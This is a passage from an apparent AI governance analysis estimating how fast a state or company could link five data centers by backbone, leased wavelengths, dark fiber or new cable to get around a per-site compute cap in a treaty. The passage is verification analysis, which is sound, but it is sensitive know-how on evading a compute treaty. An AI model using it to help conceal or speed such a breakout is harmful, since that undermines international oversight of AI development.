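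The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes CENI as a general test infrastructure for research on future networks, and RCC lists 128 connected test networks and room for 4,096 simultaneous tests. So there is little public evidence that CENI has the capacity for ordinary synchronization between large sites. But 100 Gbit/s is about six times what the trillion-parameter example needs with low-communication training and a steady exchange, and the state could add equipment to the existing fiber. For large sites in those 40 cities, a cautious analyst should assume that a usable link already exists.

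China is also building a national integrated computing network. According to China Daily (2026), it schedules computing tasks across the country so that each one goes to a suitable center. Sending a whole task to one center requires far less communication than splitting it among five. The scheduling system would help a state find free chips for a breakout, but it is not evidence of joint training.

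### Why link time can be close to zero

On a private backbone, the fiber, amplifiers and transponders are already working. The owner only has to reserve capacity in software for the training traffic and check that the network can handle the load. A reasonable estimate for this work is a few hours to a few days.

Published figures suggest that the large operators have enough capacity. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 Tbit/s, according to Lockwood. Microsoft Azure advertises more than 4 Pbit/s for its entire wide-area network. These are probably totals over many routes, so they don't show the capacity between any two sites. At 1.6 Tbit/s each, the five links between the sites would use 2 percent of the AI WAN's capacity or 0.2 percent of the wider network's. At 32 Tbit/s each, they would use 40 percent of the AI WAN's capacity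 or 4 percent of the wider network's.

*How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) reports that traffic on Google's wide-area network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or about 58 percent a year and 4 percent a month. The 4 percent of extra demand discussed above is therefore about one month's normal growth for an operator with a network the size of Azure's and growth like Google's.

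The owner may still have to displace other traffic on particular routes. Operators normally keep some capacity free for rerouting traffic when a cable breaks. Using this reserve for training displaces nobody, but it makes outages more likely. After that, the owner can delay non-urgent traffic, such as backups and copies of large data sets. Customers would notice slower service only on crowded routes. Microsoft's AI WAN is separate from its general cloud traffic, so a large training run there would mostly displace other AI work. Google shares its network among many users and would have to override the software that divides bandwidth fairly among them.

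The training software strongly affects how much traffic the owner displaces. Koley and Singh warn that traditional networks were not built for the sudden bursts that AI jobs produce. Sites that stop and wait for each exchange would send 32 Tbit/s for half a second and almost nothing for the next 9.5 seconds. The owner would have to keep that capacity available all the time, although traffic that tolerates interruptions could use the gaps. Sites that send in the background need a steady 1.6 Tbit/s, so they displace a twentieth as much.

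The slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring, so an analyst should check each site's own connection instead of relying on national totals. If one site needs more transponders, the link time is the time it takes to install them there.

A site cap would probably make the backbone case more common. Google distributes AI work over several campuses because no single site has enough space and power, and Microsoft gives the same reason for building a second Fairwater site so far from the first. A cap would give every large developer another reason to spread work across sites, and the resulting networks would serve a legitimate purpose until the developer decided to combine its sites into one training cluster.

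### Ordering a wavelength

An owner without a backbone can lease wavelengths from a carrier. An order usually goes through these steps:

1. The customer asks for a quote, giving the two addresses, the data rate and the length of the contract.
2. The carrier checks the route. It needs fiber into both buildings, a free channel all the way between them, and equipment that can send the signal that far at the requested rate.
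3. The carrier assigns a port on its equipment at each end. Technicians connect each port to the customer's equipment with a cross-connect, a short cable inside the building.
4. The carrier turns on the channel, sends test data in both directions and counts the errors.
5. The carrier hands over the circuit, and the customer starts paying for it.

None of this takes long if everything is in place. Delays come from waiting for quotes, discovering gaps in the route and ordering missing equipment. Carriers that advertise fast delivery have done the engineering in advance on selected routes.

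Lumen, another American carrier, promises delivery in 20 days under its RapidRoutes service, but only between qualifying pairs among more than 350 data centers, according to its *Wavelength RapidRoutes*. Zayo's American service can turn on a wavelength within a day, down from 45 days or more, according to a Zayo executive quoted by IEEE ComSoc. In Europe, Zayo promises five working days and says the industry standard is over 30, according to Computer Weekly's *Zayo lights up European fibre connectivity with Waves on Demand*. Converge Digest wrote in its coverage of the RapidRoutes launch that ordinary orders can take months.

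| Offer | Data rate | Advertised time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zayo, United States | Mostly 100 Gbit/s | Within a day | Eight prepared routes in 2023; 400 Gbit/s only between Newark and New York |
| Zayo, Europe | 100 Gbit/s | 5 working days | Prepared routes among seven cities |
| Lumen, fastest offer | 100 Gbit/s | From 10 business days | Routes that Lumen has prepared |
| Lumen, standard offer | 100 or 400 Gbit/s | 20 days | Qualifying pairs of data centers |
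| Ordinary order | Any | 30 to 45 days or more, sometimes months | Fiber already reaches both buildings |

The fast times are sellers' promises, and "as few as 10 business days" describes the best case. The slow times also come from companies that were advertising something faster, so the companies may have exaggerated the usual wait, although Zayo cited a survey by the research firm Omdia to support its claim that ordering wavelengths has become slower across the industry. For a few wavelengths between well-connected buildings, 20 days is a reasonable low estimate at 400 Gbit/s, and 45 to 90 days is reasonable for an ordinary route. The shortest times in the table are mostly for 100 Gbit/s circuits, and it would take four of those to match one 400 Gbit/s wavelength.

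### Whether leasing scales

In the trillion-parameter example, a link needs four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths if the sites exchange gradients in the background, or 80 if they stop and wait for each exchange. Carriers can supply four fairly easily, but 80 would take up most of a typical route.

IEEE ComSoc reports that in 2022 Zayo equipped 24 long-distance routes with "926TB" of wavelength capacity. The unit is presumably terabits per second, which gives an average of 38.6 Tbit/s per route. This total includes channels that other customers already use. For comparison, Converge Digest reports a Lumen plan to add 1.26 "petabytes" of capacity at more than 300 locations. Assuming that means petabits per second, the average location would get about 4.2 Tbit/s. Each site in a ring connects to two neighbors, so it needs twice the capacity of one link.

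| Order per link | Capacity | Share of an average Zayo route | Share of the average new capacity at a Lumen location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wavelength | 0.4 Tbit/s | 1 percent | 19 percent |
| 4 wavelengths | 1.6 Tbit/s | 4 percent | 76 percent |
| 16 wavelengths | 6.4 Tbit/s | 17 percent | 3 times |
| 80 wavelengths | 32 Tbit/s | 83 percent | 15 times |

The averages are crude, because busy routes have more capacity than quiet ones and both carriers have other equipment. But they suggest that a fast-delivery service could handle one wavelength per link and perhaps four, while 80 would exceed the ready stock almost everywhere. At 80 per link, the order for all five sites comes to 400 wavelengths with 800 ports, about a quarter of everything Lumen planned to add. The carrier would have to order and install transponders, and probably put more fiber into service. The customer would then be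 paying the carrier to light spare fiber, and the wait would depend on how long that work takes.

An owner could divide a large order among several carriers and routes. The paths needn't be equally long, because a 1,000 km detour delays the signal by about 5 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a 10-second training step.

The owner could also start training before the full order arrives. Suppose four wavelengths per link arrive on day 20 and the other 76 on day 60, and the sites stop and wait for each exchange. The whole run would take 117 days with four wavelengths, so the sites would complete about a third of it by day 60. The rest would take another 40 days at full capacity, and the run would end on day 100. An owner who waited for all 80 wavelengths would finish on day 121, so an estimate that assumes training starts with the last delivery would put the end three weeks too late.

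If the chosen route is full, the carrier can send the signal through other cities, add channels to a fiber pair that still has room, or light another pair. If it has no spare fiber, it must lay more cable. Routes do fill up. Five of the eight projects on Zayo's list for 2023 were "overbuilds", which add cable along a route the company already serves.

The advertised delivery times apply to buildings that the carrier already reaches. Lumen's qualifying data centers are concentrated in about 35 metropolitan areas, but AI developers often choose sites for their power supply instead. If a site has no lateral to the carrier's network, no lease can begin until someone builds one, so the carrier's delivery time is of little use for estimating the link time in the new-cable case.

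However, even a remote site needs some connection to serve customers, and customer traffic may need about as much capacity as low-communication training with a steady exchange. If such training works at this scale, the owner could stop serving customers and use the existing connection for training. All three illustrative cases would then have a link time close to zero.

### When the state can take the capacity

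A government may not have to wait for a carrier. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act allows the president to give some communications priority in wartime. China's three main carriers are state-owned, so the Chinese government may not need a formal order.

Such powers remove the need to get a quote, sign a contract and wait in a queue. They also make a full route usable, because the carrier can disconnect other customers. Four wavelengths would take up about 4 percent of the capacity of an average Zayo route, while 80 would take up five-sixths of it and cut off many of the businesses that depend on the route.

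Technicians would still have to move cross-connects and sometimes join several wavelengths end to end, because existing wavelengths end in their current customers' buildings. If fiber already reaches the sites, a rough estimate is a few days for four wavelengths per link and a few weeks for 80. For a commercial customer, the same work would take weeks for four and months for 80. A state could also take over a cloud company's private backbone. Sites with different owners would then fall under the backbone case, if the backbone reaches them. Where a site has no lateral, a government can speed up permits, but crews still have to lay the cable.

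## Lighting spare dark fiber

A carrier with no free wavelengths on a route may still have unused fiber in the same cable. Most of the cost of a cable goes into permits and digging, so carriers usually bury many more strands than they need at first. An owner who gets the right to an unused pair can install its own equipment and use the pair's full capacity. This can take less than four weeks or more than a year, depending mostly on whether the owner already has the optical equipment.

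### The job in order

Lighting a pair takes seven steps:

1. Find unused pairs on a continuous route. The owner needs one pair, or several that crews can join end to end, all the way between the two sites. Carriers keep records of their strands, but the route may cross several carriers' networks, and old records contain mistakes.
2. Secure the right to use them. The owner can lease the pair or buy an indefeasible right of use, a long contract (often 20 years) under which the carrier still owns and repairs the cable. The contract also has to cover space and power in the carrier's amplifier huts.
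3. Complete the path. Crews build any missing laterals. Where the path moves from one cable to another, they splice the fibers, which means melting the ends of two strands together.
4. Test the fiber. Technicians send pulses of light down each strand and time the reflections to find out how much light the strand loses and where. They also measure how much it blurs the signal, which can be a problem in older cable at high data rates.
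5. Install transponders and multiplexers. Each site needs one transponder per channel. A multiplexer combines the channels on one fiber, and another at the far end separates them.
6. Equip the amplifier sites. If the route already carries traffic on other pairs, the huts already exist and crews only have to add units to a rack. A new hut needs land, a building and a power connection, which can take many months.
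7. Turn up and test the channels. Engineers adjust the amplifiers until all channels arrive at a similar strength. Then they send test data, often for a day or more, and count the errors.

The times below are rough estimates for a 300 km link with existing huts and equipment at hand. The fast times assume that a government orders the work and fiber already reaches both sites.

| Step | Usual time | Fast time | Can it overlap with other steps? |
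|---|---|---|---|
| Find unused pairs | 14 days | 3 days | Only with preparations at the owner's sites |
| Secure the rights | 45 days | 1 day | Only with preparations at the owner's sites |
| Laterals and splices | 60 days with a short lateral, 7 days for splices alone | 5 days | Yes, with all equipment work |
| Test the fiber | 7 days | 4 days | Yes, with all equipment work |
| Transponders and multiplexers | 14 days | 7 days | Yes, with everything before turn-up |
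| Amplifier sites | 21 days | 10 days | Yes, once the owner may enter the huts |
| Turn up and test channels | 10 days | 5 days | No, it needs everything else finished |

Only the last step has an advertised time for comparison. Zayo offers to activate a leased wavelength within a day, but that adds one channel to a working line. On a newly lit fiber pair, engineers must balance the whole line before they can test any channel.

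### How the equipment changes with distance

Good fiber loses about 4.5 percent of the light per kilometer, so about one-fortieth of the signal remains after 80 km and about one-millionth after 300 km.

Over a few tens of kilometers, the owner needs only pluggable optics, which are transponders small enough to slot into a network switch or router. Cisco (2025) lists a reach of 120 km for standard modules of this kind at 400 and 800 Gbit/s. Toward the upper end of that range, the signal needs an amplifier at each site but no equipment between the sites.

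Longer links need amplifier sites roughly every 80 km. Zayo's 622-mile (about 1,000 km) dark-fiber route from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, has 13 of them, according to Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI*. That works out at one every 72 km.

Pluggable optics also work on amplified routes. Cignal AI's *800g coherent pluggable shipments to exceed 1b revenue in 2026* (2025) reports that the largest cloud companies, led by Meta, are adopting a longer-reach type called 800ZR+ to connect data centers at different sites. Its performance rivals that of the larger transponders traditionally used on such routes.

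Each amplifier adds noise and strengthens the noise already in the signal, so after enough amplifiers the receiver can no longer read the data reliably. A very long route therefore needs regeneration, in which equipment partway along converts every channel back into data and retransmits it as a fresh signal. At 800 Gbit/s this may become necessary beyond 1,000 km, depending on the fiber and the transponders. The best equipment reaches much farther. IEEE ComSoc's *How will fiber and equipment vendors meet the increased demand* lists a demonstration in which Lumen and the optical equipment maker Ciena sent 1.2 Tbit/s on one wavelength over 3,050 km. Each regeneration point needs two transponders per channel, as many as the two ends of the link combined.

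### Counting the equipment for a 300 km link

A 300 km link divides into four spans of 75 km, with three amplifier sites between them. Each of these sites needs one amplifier per direction, which makes six. Each end needs one for outgoing light and one for incoming light, which brings the total to ten. At Zayo's average spacing of 72 km, the link would need a fifth span and a fourth amplifier site.

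At 800 Gbit/s per channel, 32 Tbit/s takes 40 channels and therefore 80 transponders. An ordinary set of amplifiers covers a band of light with room for only about 32 such channels. The owner can add a set for a neighboring band or light a second pair of fibers. Either option doubles the number of amplifiers to 20 but uses the same three sites.

| | 1.6 Tbit/s | 32 Tbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Channels of 800 Gbit/s | 2 | 40 |
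| Transponders, one link | 4 | 80 |
| Amplifier sites, one link | 3 | 3 |
| Amplifiers, one link | 10 | 20 |
| Transponders, ring of five links | 20 | 400 |
| Amplifier sites, ring of five links | 15 | 15 |
| Amplifiers, ring of five links | 50 | 100 |

Sending gradients in the background cuts the number of transponders by a factor of 20, but it only halves the number of amplifiers and doesn't change the number of sites. An owner who needs one or two channels therefore does almost as much fieldwork as one who needs 40. For small links, leasing wavelengths is usually better because the carrier has already done that work.

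As in Epoch AI's design, cost is no obstacle. At the same $5,000 each, 400 transponders would cost $2 million, while the 500,000 H100-equivalents at the five sites would cost roughly $15 billion at 2025 prices. Even if the owner paid ten times the normal price to get transponders quickly, they would cost only about 0.1% as much as the chips.

### Whether spare fiber exists near AI sites

The United States has plenty of fiber overall. IEEE ComSoc quotes an executive at the cable maker STL who puts the total at 159.6 million fiber miles, including strands already in use. One pair around a ring of five 300 km links would take about 1,900 fiber miles, or roughly a thousandth of one percent of that total. But the owner needs unused pairs on five particular routes, and carriers generally don't disclose how many pairs are free on each route, so outsiders have to infer the number from sales and construction.

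Sales are growing quickly. Zayo's 2025 purchasing data from nearly 6,000 customers, reported by Data Center Frontier, shows that demand for long-haul dark fiber doubled in a year. Demand within metropolitan areas grew as much as 20-fold in some AI-driven markets, though a market that starts small can grow 20-fold without using much fiber. Data center customers bought 2.6 times as much wavelength capacity. Zayo sells these products and benefits if customers expect a shortage, but it is also investing its own money in the expectation of one.

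Zayo is adding about 3,000 route miles on six new long-haul routes and more than 5,000 miles of extra cable along ten existing corridors. The extra cable suggests that free pairs are running short on those corridors, which include Dallas–Atlanta, Denver–Dallas and Columbus–Ashburn. The new routes, such as Omaha–Chicago and Las Vegas–Reno, follow data centers that developers have sited where they can get power. Data Center Frontier notes that places with plenty of power can still lack good connections. Zayo intends to keep some of the new capacity for future customers, so the construction will also create spare fiber.

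Verizon's July 2026 deal with Google suggests that there is still spare fiber for sale on existing networks. Google agreed to pay well over $1 billion to use Verizon's dark fiber between Google's data centers. Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Inks $1 Billion Fiber Deal with Google* (2026) quotes Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, as saying the deal covered "several of our dark fiber routes", which sounds like fiber that was already in the ground. But in Fierce Network's *Verizon touts $1B deal with Google to connect AI data centers*, David Barden of New Street Research asks whether the business is construction or reselling existing capacity, and Peter Supino of Wolfe Research wonders how much of the promised revenue is low-margin construction.

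Verizon's dark fiber deal with Google probably involves both existing fiber and new construction. Sebastian Barros, a telecom writer quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Verizon’s $1 Billion Google Dark Fiber Deal Highlights Importance of Optical Networks*, writes that Verizon will use existing fiber where possible and build new routes where necessary. Converge Digest's *Verizon Positions AI Connect as New Growth Engine* reports that Verizon plans to build only after customers have signed and expects noticeable revenue from this business in 2027. That timing weakly suggests that large dark-fiber deals can take half a year or more to deliver, though payments may also start late for other reasons.

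Google bought this fiber even though it already had more than two million miles of lit fiber, according to Barros. A treaty violator wouldn't necessarily struggle to find a pair, because a linked cluster needs far less fiber than a large cloud company. In a cable with 240 strands, the density Zayo planned in 2023, even the two-pair version of the 32 Tbit/s link would use less than 2 percent of the strands. A route can therefore have room for this link even if it is too full for a company that wants dozens of pairs.

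Fiber that carriers have sold may not be in use. Large cloud companies and other carriers made 95 percent of long-haul fiber purchases from Zayo, and buyers often take more pairs than they light immediately. A shortage on the open market could therefore mean that the companies most likely to own large AI sites already hold the spare pairs and would not need to find and contract for more.

A cautious analyst should assume that at least one spare fiber pair is available between sites near major cities or along established long-haul routes. For remote sites, the analyst should check the actual route. If any stretch has no free pair, the owner needs a detour or new cable, which is also in short supply from manufacturers.

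### Waiting for equipment in 2026

The wait for optical equipment grew quickly during 2026. When Jimmy Yu of the market research firm Dell'Oro reviewed the 2025 market, he was increasingly worried about the supply of optical components but had not yet heard of any problems (Fierce Network, *Dell’Oro*). By May 2026 he was seeing growing backlogs and longer lead times (Signal Integrity Journal, *optical transport equipment market forecast to grow 16 percent in 2026*). In the third quarter, major vendors quoted delivery dates as late as 2028 (IEEE ComSoc, *Dell’Oro*). The latest of those dates are at least 13 months after late November 2026.

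Delivery dates in 2028 are the latest in the range and may apply mainly to large systems or to buyers without a supply agreement. Ciena's order book gives a rough estimate of the average wait. In December 2025 the company said it was "essentially sold out", with a backlog of about $5 billion. By June 2026 the backlog was $7.7 billion, against $1.57 billion in quarterly revenue, as the Chinese financial journalist 鲍 reported in *Ciena电话会：业绩狂飙40%*. At that rate Ciena would need almost 15 months to fill its existing orders. The actual average could be shorter, since Ciena's output is growing and some customers may have ordered for later delivery. But the backlog has also grown, reaching $8.5 billion by September, according to Insider Monkey's *Ciena’s (CIEN) Backlog Just Hit $8.5B and Keeps Climbing*.

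Much of the delay comes from the lasers. Transponders need a laser to produce the signal, and amplifiers need pump lasers to strengthen it. The chief executive of Lumentum, a major laser maker, said in March 2026 that the company was sold out until the end of 2027 (Phillips 2026, *Lumentum CEO*). IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* describes a severe shortage in August of laser chips made from indium phosphide, a semiconductor. A summary of a later Lumentum earnings call, Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, reports that supply bottlenecks were gradually easing and that shipments of pump lasers had risen sharply. It also mentions long-term contracts that cover future demand, so a new customer may get little of the extra output.

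| Product | Evidence from 2026 | Reasonable planning figure for a new buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Transponders | Vendors quote dates into 2028; Ciena's backlog equals almost 15 months of revenue | 6 to 15 months |
| Amplifiers and multiplexers | The same vendors and backlogs | 6 to 15 months |
| Lasers, for equipment makers | Lumentum sold out until the end of 2027 | More than a year |

The planning figures are estimates for buyers who join the queue without special treatment. IEEE ComSoc points out that large cloud companies can reserve supply years ahead, while ordinary carriers may receive less. China also has its own large equipment makers, such as Huawei and ZTE, so backlogs at American companies are poor evidence of how long a Chinese state project would wait.

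A surprise order is especially hard to fill. Yu explains in Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar* that suppliers ask customers how much they will need in the coming year, and that customers who guess too low then face shortages of the items that take longest to supply. These shortages are a serious obstacle for an owner without regular orders, but a cloud company that regularly orders thousands of transponders could use its next delivery for the linked cluster.

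### Equipment from storage and from other routes

Operators keep some spare equipment to replace failed units, but probably not enough for a whole ring. Ciena's executives say customers now install new equipment immediately instead of stockpiling it, as they did during the pandemic. So an owner who needs 400 transponders quickly is more likely to find them in use on working routes than in storage.

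Taking transponders from other routes is fairly easy. Technicians remove a module at each end of a channel, and the other channels on that route keep working. If Microsoft's whole network used 800 Gbit/s channels to carry the 4 Pbit/s that Azure advertises, it would contain about 10,000 transponders, and the ring would need 4 percent of them. Many operators now buy open line systems, which are amplifiers and multiplexers that accept transponders from different manufacturers. IEEE ComSoc reports that sales of these systems grew almost 90 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. As they become more common, a borrowed transponder is more likely to be compatible with the route it is moved to.

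Amplifiers are harder to take because every channel on a fiber pair passes through them, so removing one interrupts all of the pair's traffic. To equip a 300 km link for 1.6 Tbit/s, the owner would have to give up roughly one working pair of the same length. A large operator could reroute that traffic, but a small one might have no other route.

Refurbished equipment is another source, which Comtek's *Optical Network Hardware Market* recommends as a way around shortages. Comtek sells repair and refurbishment. Older equipment may support only 100 or 200 Gbit/s per channel, which is too slow for a 32 Tbit/s link on one or two fiber pairs. But at 200 Gbit/s, eight channels would carry the 1.6 Tbit/s that sites need if they send gradients in the background, and a low-communication run would need fewer.

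### How long the whole job takes

The fiber and equipment work can go on at the same time until turn-up. If the sites need short laterals, the fiber is ready on day 126 at the usual pace. The owner can order equipment on day 14, when engineers know the route, and needs 21 days after delivery to equip the amplifier sites. With delivery time in days:

link time = 10 + the larger of 126 and (35 + delivery time)

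An equipment delivery time of up to 91 days doesn't lengthen the link time, because the fiber isn't ready any sooner. Each day beyond that adds one day. If the owner already has the equipment, the limit is access to the huts, which starts with the contract on day 59.

| Situation | Fiber ready | Equipment installed | Link time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order; fiber at both sites; equipment from other routes | Day 13 | Day 20 | 25 days |
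| Owner already holds the pairs; fiber at both sites; equipment in store | Day 14 | Day 21 | 31 days |
| New contract; fiber at both sites; equipment in store | Day 73 | Day 80 | 90 days |
| New contract; short laterals; equipment in store | Day 126 | Day 80 | 136 days |
| New contract; short laterals; delivery in 6 months | Day 126 | Day 215 | 225 days |
| New contract; short laterals; delivery in 15 months | Day 126 | Day 485 | 495 days |

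Having the equipment in stock shortens the slowest case by almost a year. But if delivery takes more than about eight months, one site could finish the run alone, in 292 days, before the link is ready. An owner facing that wait would lease whatever wavelengths were available or use a low-communication training method.

These times are for one link. Separate crews can build all five links at once, and the ring is then complete when the slowest one is finished. The owner can start training once any four are finished, because four links connect the five sites in a chain. Traffic that would have crossed the missing link goes back through the other four, so each direction of those links carries 25.6 Tbit per exchange instead of 12.8. At 32 Tbit/s, the exchange takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.4, which hardly slows a 10-second training step.

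An owner who plans ahead can avoid the equipment delay by ordering amplifiers and transponders a year early as part of a normal network expansion, and by buying rights to spare fiber pairs in the same way. The 2026 shortage would then slow only an owner who decided suddenly. A treaty based on that delay would have to include monitoring of equipment stocks and unused fiber rights as well as construction.

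## Laying new cable

Where no usable fiber runs between two sites, crews have to lay some. They may need only a lateral of a few kilometers to the nearest existing route, or a new long-distance route of several hundred kilometers. A company can usually finish a lateral within half a year, but a long route often takes two to four years. A government that waives permit requirements and takes cable from other projects could do either job much faster.

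### How crews build a route

The builder first surveys a path. It normally follows a road, because the road authority controls a continuous strip of land that trucks can reach. The builder then needs permission from everyone who owns or manages land on the path. For a 10 km lateral, that may be one county and a few private owners.

A long route can require several environmental reviews. Zayo's route from Umatilla, Oregon, through Prineville to Reno, Nevada, crosses land managed by three federal agencies, and each carried out its own. The Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project* (2022) covers only the 93 miles (150 km) on the bureau's land, for which it sought to consult 12 Native American tribes. The engineering firm Stantec surveyed plants, wetlands, wildlife and archaeological sites for the 434 miles between Prineville and Reno (*Prineville Reno Fiber Optic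 Network*).

Short laterals can often avoid this. A draft decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (2015) describes a fast-track process under which one carrier had to give 21 days' notice of any construction exempt from environmental review. Other construction required a formal application and an environmental assessment.

Crews usually bury empty plastic conduit and put the cable into it later. The Bureau of Land Management describes three ways of burying it:

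- In soft ground, a vibrating blade cuts a narrow furrow and feeds the conduit into it in a single pass.
- In rocky ground, excavators with rock saws or hammers dig a trench 12 inches wide and 36 inches deep. The bureau expected much of the route to need this slower method.
- At streams and paved roads, a drill pushes the conduit through underground from a small pit on one side to a pit on the other.

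Much of the work is at crossings. Between Fort Rock, Oregon, and Reno, the bureau counted 426 places where the conduit had to pass a culvert and 42 where it could hang from a bridge. Crews also install a small underground vault for joining lengths of cable every 2,500 to 3,500 feet (760 to 1,070 m). If utility poles already line the road, crews can avoid digging by hanging the cable from them, but the owner of the poles has to agree and may need to replace weak ones first.

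A long route also needs amplifier huts, while a 10 km lateral needs none. Both jobs end with splicing and testing.

Crews bury the conduit before installing the cable, so the cable can arrive while they are still digging. Builders tend to bury more conduits than they need. Zayo, for example, planned three along most of the Prineville–Reno route and up to six in parts of California. Anyone who has the right to use an empty conduit can add a cable later with hardly any digging.

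### From Umatilla to Reno in almost eight years

Zayo announced the route on February 7, 2018, with a large internet company as its main customer (Zayo, 2018). It announced completion on November 12, 2025. The finished route is 622 miles (1,001 km) long and has 13 amplifier huts (Zayo, 2025).

Permits took much of the time between those dates. The Bureau of Land Management first wrote to the tribes in January 2020 and published its assessment 26 months later. Zayo applied to California's utility regulator in October 2020. The regulator took 32 months, until May 2023, to issue a report supporting the project's exemption from the state's environmental review law, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Purpose and Preparation of Senate Bill (SB) 156 Exemption Report* (2023). Lightwave's *Zayo completes deployment of three U.S. dark fiber long-haul routes* had reported a target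 of the first half of 2022, which Zayo missed by more than three years.

Zayo began building before it had every permit. NTIA, the federal agency that helped pay for the route, noted that the company had funded construction privately before the agency adopted the bureau's assessment (NTIA, 2023). That work was probably in Oregon and Nevada, because Zayo had reported no construction on the California section by September 2023.

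The California section is the best documented. It is 193 miles (311 km) long, and Zayo had to report its progress every six months as a condition of the federal grant. The planned and actual dates in Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2026) show where the delays occurred:

| Work on the California section | Planned time | Planned finish | Reported complete by |
|---|---|---|---|
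| Environmental assessment | 122 days | October 2023 | March 2024 |
| Rights of way | 274 days | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Construction permits | 365 days | June 2024 | September 2024 |
| Buying cable, huts and materials | 488 days | October 2024 | March 2026 |
| Building the route and two huts | 351 days | October 2024 | March 2026 |
| Installing electronic equipment | 183 days | December 2024 | March 2026 |
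| Testing | 91 days | December 2024 | March 2026 |

Many of these steps overlapped. The plan also began in July 2023, after years of environmental work, so a complete assessment would take far longer than 122 days.

Weather and rock slowed construction. Between October 2024 and March 2025, crews lost 31 working days to snow, rain and cold, according to Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2025). Snow on the route and waterlogged ground stopped them for another 60 days, bringing the total to 91 days, or half of the six months. Crews had finished the hut foundations by September 2024, and two huts received power in the following six months. A flood at the last hut later delayed equipment installation.

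### Kilometers per month

| Build | Length | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umatilla–Reno, announcement to completion | 1,001 km | 93 months | 11 km per month |
| California section, construction only | 311 km | About 24 months | 13 km per month |
| California section, best six months | About 155 km | 6 months | 26 km per month |
| Chicago–New Jersey, construction only | About 1,330 km | About 18 months | 74 km per month |

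The 24-month figure is based on the assumption that construction in California began on the planned date in November 2023. The fastest six months were April to September 2024, when reported progress rose from 10 to 60 percent. Those percentages mainly reflect spending, so the distance calculated from them is approximate.

The Chicago–New Jersey line shows that a builder with enough money and workers can lay cable much faster. Spread Networks built the line, which opened in 2010, for high-speed traders who would pay a lot to save a few milliseconds. More than a hundred crews worked on it at once.

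The 11 km per month is a poor guide to shorter routes. It suggests that 200 km would take 18 months, but a 200 km route across federal land may need nearly as long for permits as a 1,000 km one. A better estimate adds a fixed time for permits to the time for construction:

time = permits + length ÷ construction rate + equipment and testing

Zayo's other projects suggest that its target dates are optimistic. Lightwave reported that the company expected to finish a St. Louis to Indianapolis route by the end of 2021. *Zayo expands fiber network infrastructure including new long haul dark fiber routes* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2023) still listed it among Zayo's newest routes in July 2023.

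### The cable shortage of 2026

Cable normally takes 8 to 12 weeks to arrive. In 2026 the wait grew to more than 20 weeks in busy markets, Jeff Heynen of Dell'Oro says in Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers flex fiber muscle as telcos watch supply lines shift*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*, from around May, gives different figures for large and small buyers. Fierce Network's *Here's how big the fiber shortage really is* quotes a cable manufacturer on the two main types. Ribbon cable bonds strands in flat strips, which makes it quick to splice and popular in data centers. Loose-tube cable, common outdoors, holds the strands loosely in small tubes.

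| Buyer or type of cable | Wait |
|---|---|
| Normal wait before the shortage | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Large-volume buyers | 20 weeks |
| Smaller buyers | Up to a year |
| Ribbon cable | More than 60 weeks |
| Loose-tube cable | Delivery well into the third quarter of 2026 |

Factories cannot quickly catch up with demand because they draw fiber from glass rods called preforms, and new preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months to build. The Chinese manufacturers Hengtong and FiberHome are running at full capacity, and major Chinese producers have orders into early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Corning, the largest American producer, is expanding, but its new plants will not add output until 2027 or later. The war with Iran has also disrupted the supply of helium, which manufacturers use to cool the glass, although Corning told Fierce Network that the effect so far was minimal. The research firm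 Stratview expects the shortage to ease between 2028 and 2030.

Cable suppliers give priority to the companies most likely to own large AI sites. Meta signed a $6 billion supply agreement with Corning in January 2026, and Corning has since disclosed two deals of similar size with other large cloud companies. An analyst could assume that such an owner would wait 20 weeks for cable, and that a buyer without a supply agreement would wait a year or more.

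But a linked cluster needs very little cable. Five routes of 200 km, each with a 10 km lateral, take 1,050 km of cable. At 24 strands per cable, far more than the links need, that is about 25,000 km of fiber. Stratview expects world demand for fiber to exceed 800 million km by 2027, so the five links would use about 0.003 percent of it. At the $6.30 per kilometer that Tom's Hardware gives, the fiber would cost less than $160,000, although finished cable costs more.

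The shortage is therefore mostly a matter of who gets cable first. A government that can redirect cable already on its way to other customers need not wait for factories to make more. In the United States, for example, state plans under a federal rural broadband program call for almost 500,000 miles of fiber. Taking enough cable for five links would delay only a tiny part of that work.

### What a government could speed up

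Permits are the easiest delay to remove, because governments impose them. California did this for Zayo, although slowly, when its Public Utilities Commission approved the project and exempted it from state environmental review under a 2021 broadband law. A government in a hurry could exempt a route on the first day. It could also run the cable along its own roads, leaving few private owners to negotiate with.

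Power for the huts is not a serious obstacle either, because a truck can deliver a shipping container with amplifiers and a diesel generator.

Workers are harder to find. Fierce Network quotes an industry official who expects too few crews for rural broadband and fears losing more to data center projects. A government could reassign crews from other projects or use military engineers, but it could not train many new specialists within a few months. The research firm RVA predicts that operators will need 92,000 miles of new routes for data centers over five years, an average of about 2,500 km a month. Building five links at 78 km a month each would equal roughly 16 percent of that rate, which is possible but would disrupt other projects.

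Rock and wet ground would slow digging even under a government order, but the government could avoid most of the digging by laying the cable on the surface. Zayo buries more than 98 percent of its fiber because it expects the route to last for decades and wants to protect it from fire, floods and storms. A linked cluster may need its connection for only two months. Crews could unroll armored cable along a roadside and, where vehicles might damage it, pass it through culverts or hang it from bridges or poles. Repair crews and armies already use temporary cable this way. Surface cable breaks more often than buried cable, but a second cable on another road would keep most breaks from interrupting training.

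### Working through the new-cable case

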